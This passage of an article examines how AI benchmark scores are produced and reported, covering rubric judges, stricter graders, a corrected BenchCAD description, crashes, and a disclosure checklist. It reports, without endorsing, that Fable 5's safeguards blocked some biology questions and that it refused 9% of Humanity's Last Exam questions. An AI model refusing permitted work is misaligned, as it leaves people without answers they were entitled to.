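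The average share of criteria a model meets can be much higher than the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. The tasks have about 13 criteria each, so a model that met 90% of them, with its failures spread at random, would meet all the criteria on only about 26% of tasks. Surge AI's strict rate of 29.8% for Fable 5 is therefore compatible with an average of about 90%.

Anthropic's own figures for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model are harder to explain. The table shows the average share of criteria met.

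| Document | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| June card (Mythos 5) | not named | 72.7% | 87.6% |
| September card (Fable 5) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 87.1% |

The score without tools rose by ten points in three months, although the underlying model was the same. A more lenient judge would normally raise both scores, but the score with tools hardly moved, so a change in how the PDFs reached the model seems a more likely cause. Readers still can't rule out a change of judge, because the June card doesn't name the judge for Anthropic's own runs.

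In June, Anthropic disclosed that it couldn't reproduce Surge AI's results and that its own scores were lower. It regarded its scores as a guide to differences between Claude models, which is a reasonable use for them.

Anthropic names Gemini 3 Flash as the official judge for GDP.pdf, while Artificial Analysis names Gemini 3.5 Flash. Surge AI may have upgraded its judge between the two accounts. If so, readers need the date of a run to know which model "the official judge" was.

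Artificial Analysis clearly explains how its scores compare with Surge AI's. It lists the differences in document input and judge in a small table, and states that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. It also specifies that the judge reads the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the PDF or the name of the tested model.

### Stricter graders and corrected descriptions

The June card includes a smaller finance benchmark of 53 tasks, which a model grades against reference answers. Anthropic warns that earlier published scores aren't comparable because they came from "an earlier, more lenient grader". It therefore graded several models with the new judge and reported 70.0% for Fable 5, 70.9% for Mythos Preview and 64.9% for Opus 4.7.

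That keeps the scores in the June card comparable with one another. But Anthropic doesn't state how much more lenient the old grader was, so readers can't adjust the scores in earlier cards.

The first version of the June card misdescribed how BenchCAD was scored. In this benchmark, a model writes code that recreates a three-dimensional part, and a program measures how much the result overlaps with the original. Anthropic noticed that the program crashed when models such as GPT-5.5 returned the right geometry in a slightly different form, which is a false rejection caused by style. The card described a fix for this, but the published scores came from runs without the fix. Anthropic corrected the card two weeks later.

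Anthropic expected the effect to be negligible. In September, with the fix in place, it reported that Fable 5, without tools, had an overlap score of 0.376 on a sample of 1,000 parts, compared with 0.379 for Mythos 5 in June. This supports the expectation for Claude but doesn't test the effect on GPT-5.5, one of the models in which Anthropic had seen the problem.

The correction is a good argument for releasing the scoring code, because Anthropic found its own mistake but an outside reader could not have found it from the original card.

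### Refusals and failed runs

A published score also depends on what happens when the tested model gives no proper answer. For example, Fable 5's safeguards can block a question about biology and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing fell significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% on the exam without tools. If it did equally well on the questions Fable 5 refused, replacing the refusals with its answers would add about 4.5 points to Fable 5's score.

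Published scores for this model on Humanity's Last Exam without tools include 59.0% in June and 57.8% in September from Anthropic, and 55.5% from Artificial Analysis. These differences don't measure the effect of the judge, because the June score is for Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's safeguards, and the Artificial Analysis score includes the fallback answers. Artificial Analysis also leaves out questions with images, which reduces the exam from 2,500 to 2,158 questions.

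Crashes can have a similar effect. On Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses programs to grade office tasks, Anthropic's scores for two models were three to four points higher than the public leaderboard's. Anthropic traced the gap to runs in which the leaderboard's software had produced no output, which the leaderboard counts as failures by the model. When Anthropic excluded those runs, the two sets of results matched to within ordinary variation.

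Artificial Analysis publishes detailed rules for handling failures. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews the question by hand. On GDP.pdf, a missing response from the tested model scores zero, but the company accepts a task's grading only when the judge has returned a verdict on every criterion, so the judge's failures don't count against the tested model.

### What a reader needs to reproduce a score

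The cases above suggest what a publisher should disclose. The right-hand column gives an example of why each item matters.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge's exact version and settings | Anthropic names a "Claude Opus 4.7-series grader" for one finance test, which may not identify a single model. |
| Full prompt | Anthropic's June card places DRACO's prompt in appendix C.2 of the paper, and its September card places it in C.5. |
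| Number of verdicts and how they combine | DRACO averages five, while MathArena's proof grading takes the lowest of three. |
| What the judge reads | On DRACO, Anthropic's judge reads only the final report, while the original judge read the whole transcript. |
| Extraction rules | For BenchCAD, Anthropic switched from the first block of code in a response to the last. |
| Software version and options | Two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on about half of Xin's rewritten answers. |
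| Exact set of questions | CritPT-Corrected contains 31 reworded problems. |
| Treatment of refusals and failures | Fallback answers may add about 4.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam. |
| Human-checked sample, with counts of both kinds of error | Without it, a better judge and a more lenient one can look the same. |
| Responses and verdicts for each question | Outsiders can rescore stored responses after a judge retires. |

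Most of these items would fit on one page, and the September card has more than 200 pages. The main exception is the human-checked sample, which takes substantial work to produce.

Releasing every response is harder to justify for some benchmarks because the responses can reveal private questions, and a public file of correct answers may end up in the next model's training data. Anthropic already guards against leaked answers by blocking websites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam when it lets models search the web. A publisher could instead release each verdict with a question number and no text. Outsiders could then see where two judges disagree, but they couldn't tell which one is right.

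The objection is much weaker for CharXiv's validation set, because its questions and answers are already public. The reference answer with a stray quotation mark was found only because the Stanford AIMS Lab's database lists individual verdicts.
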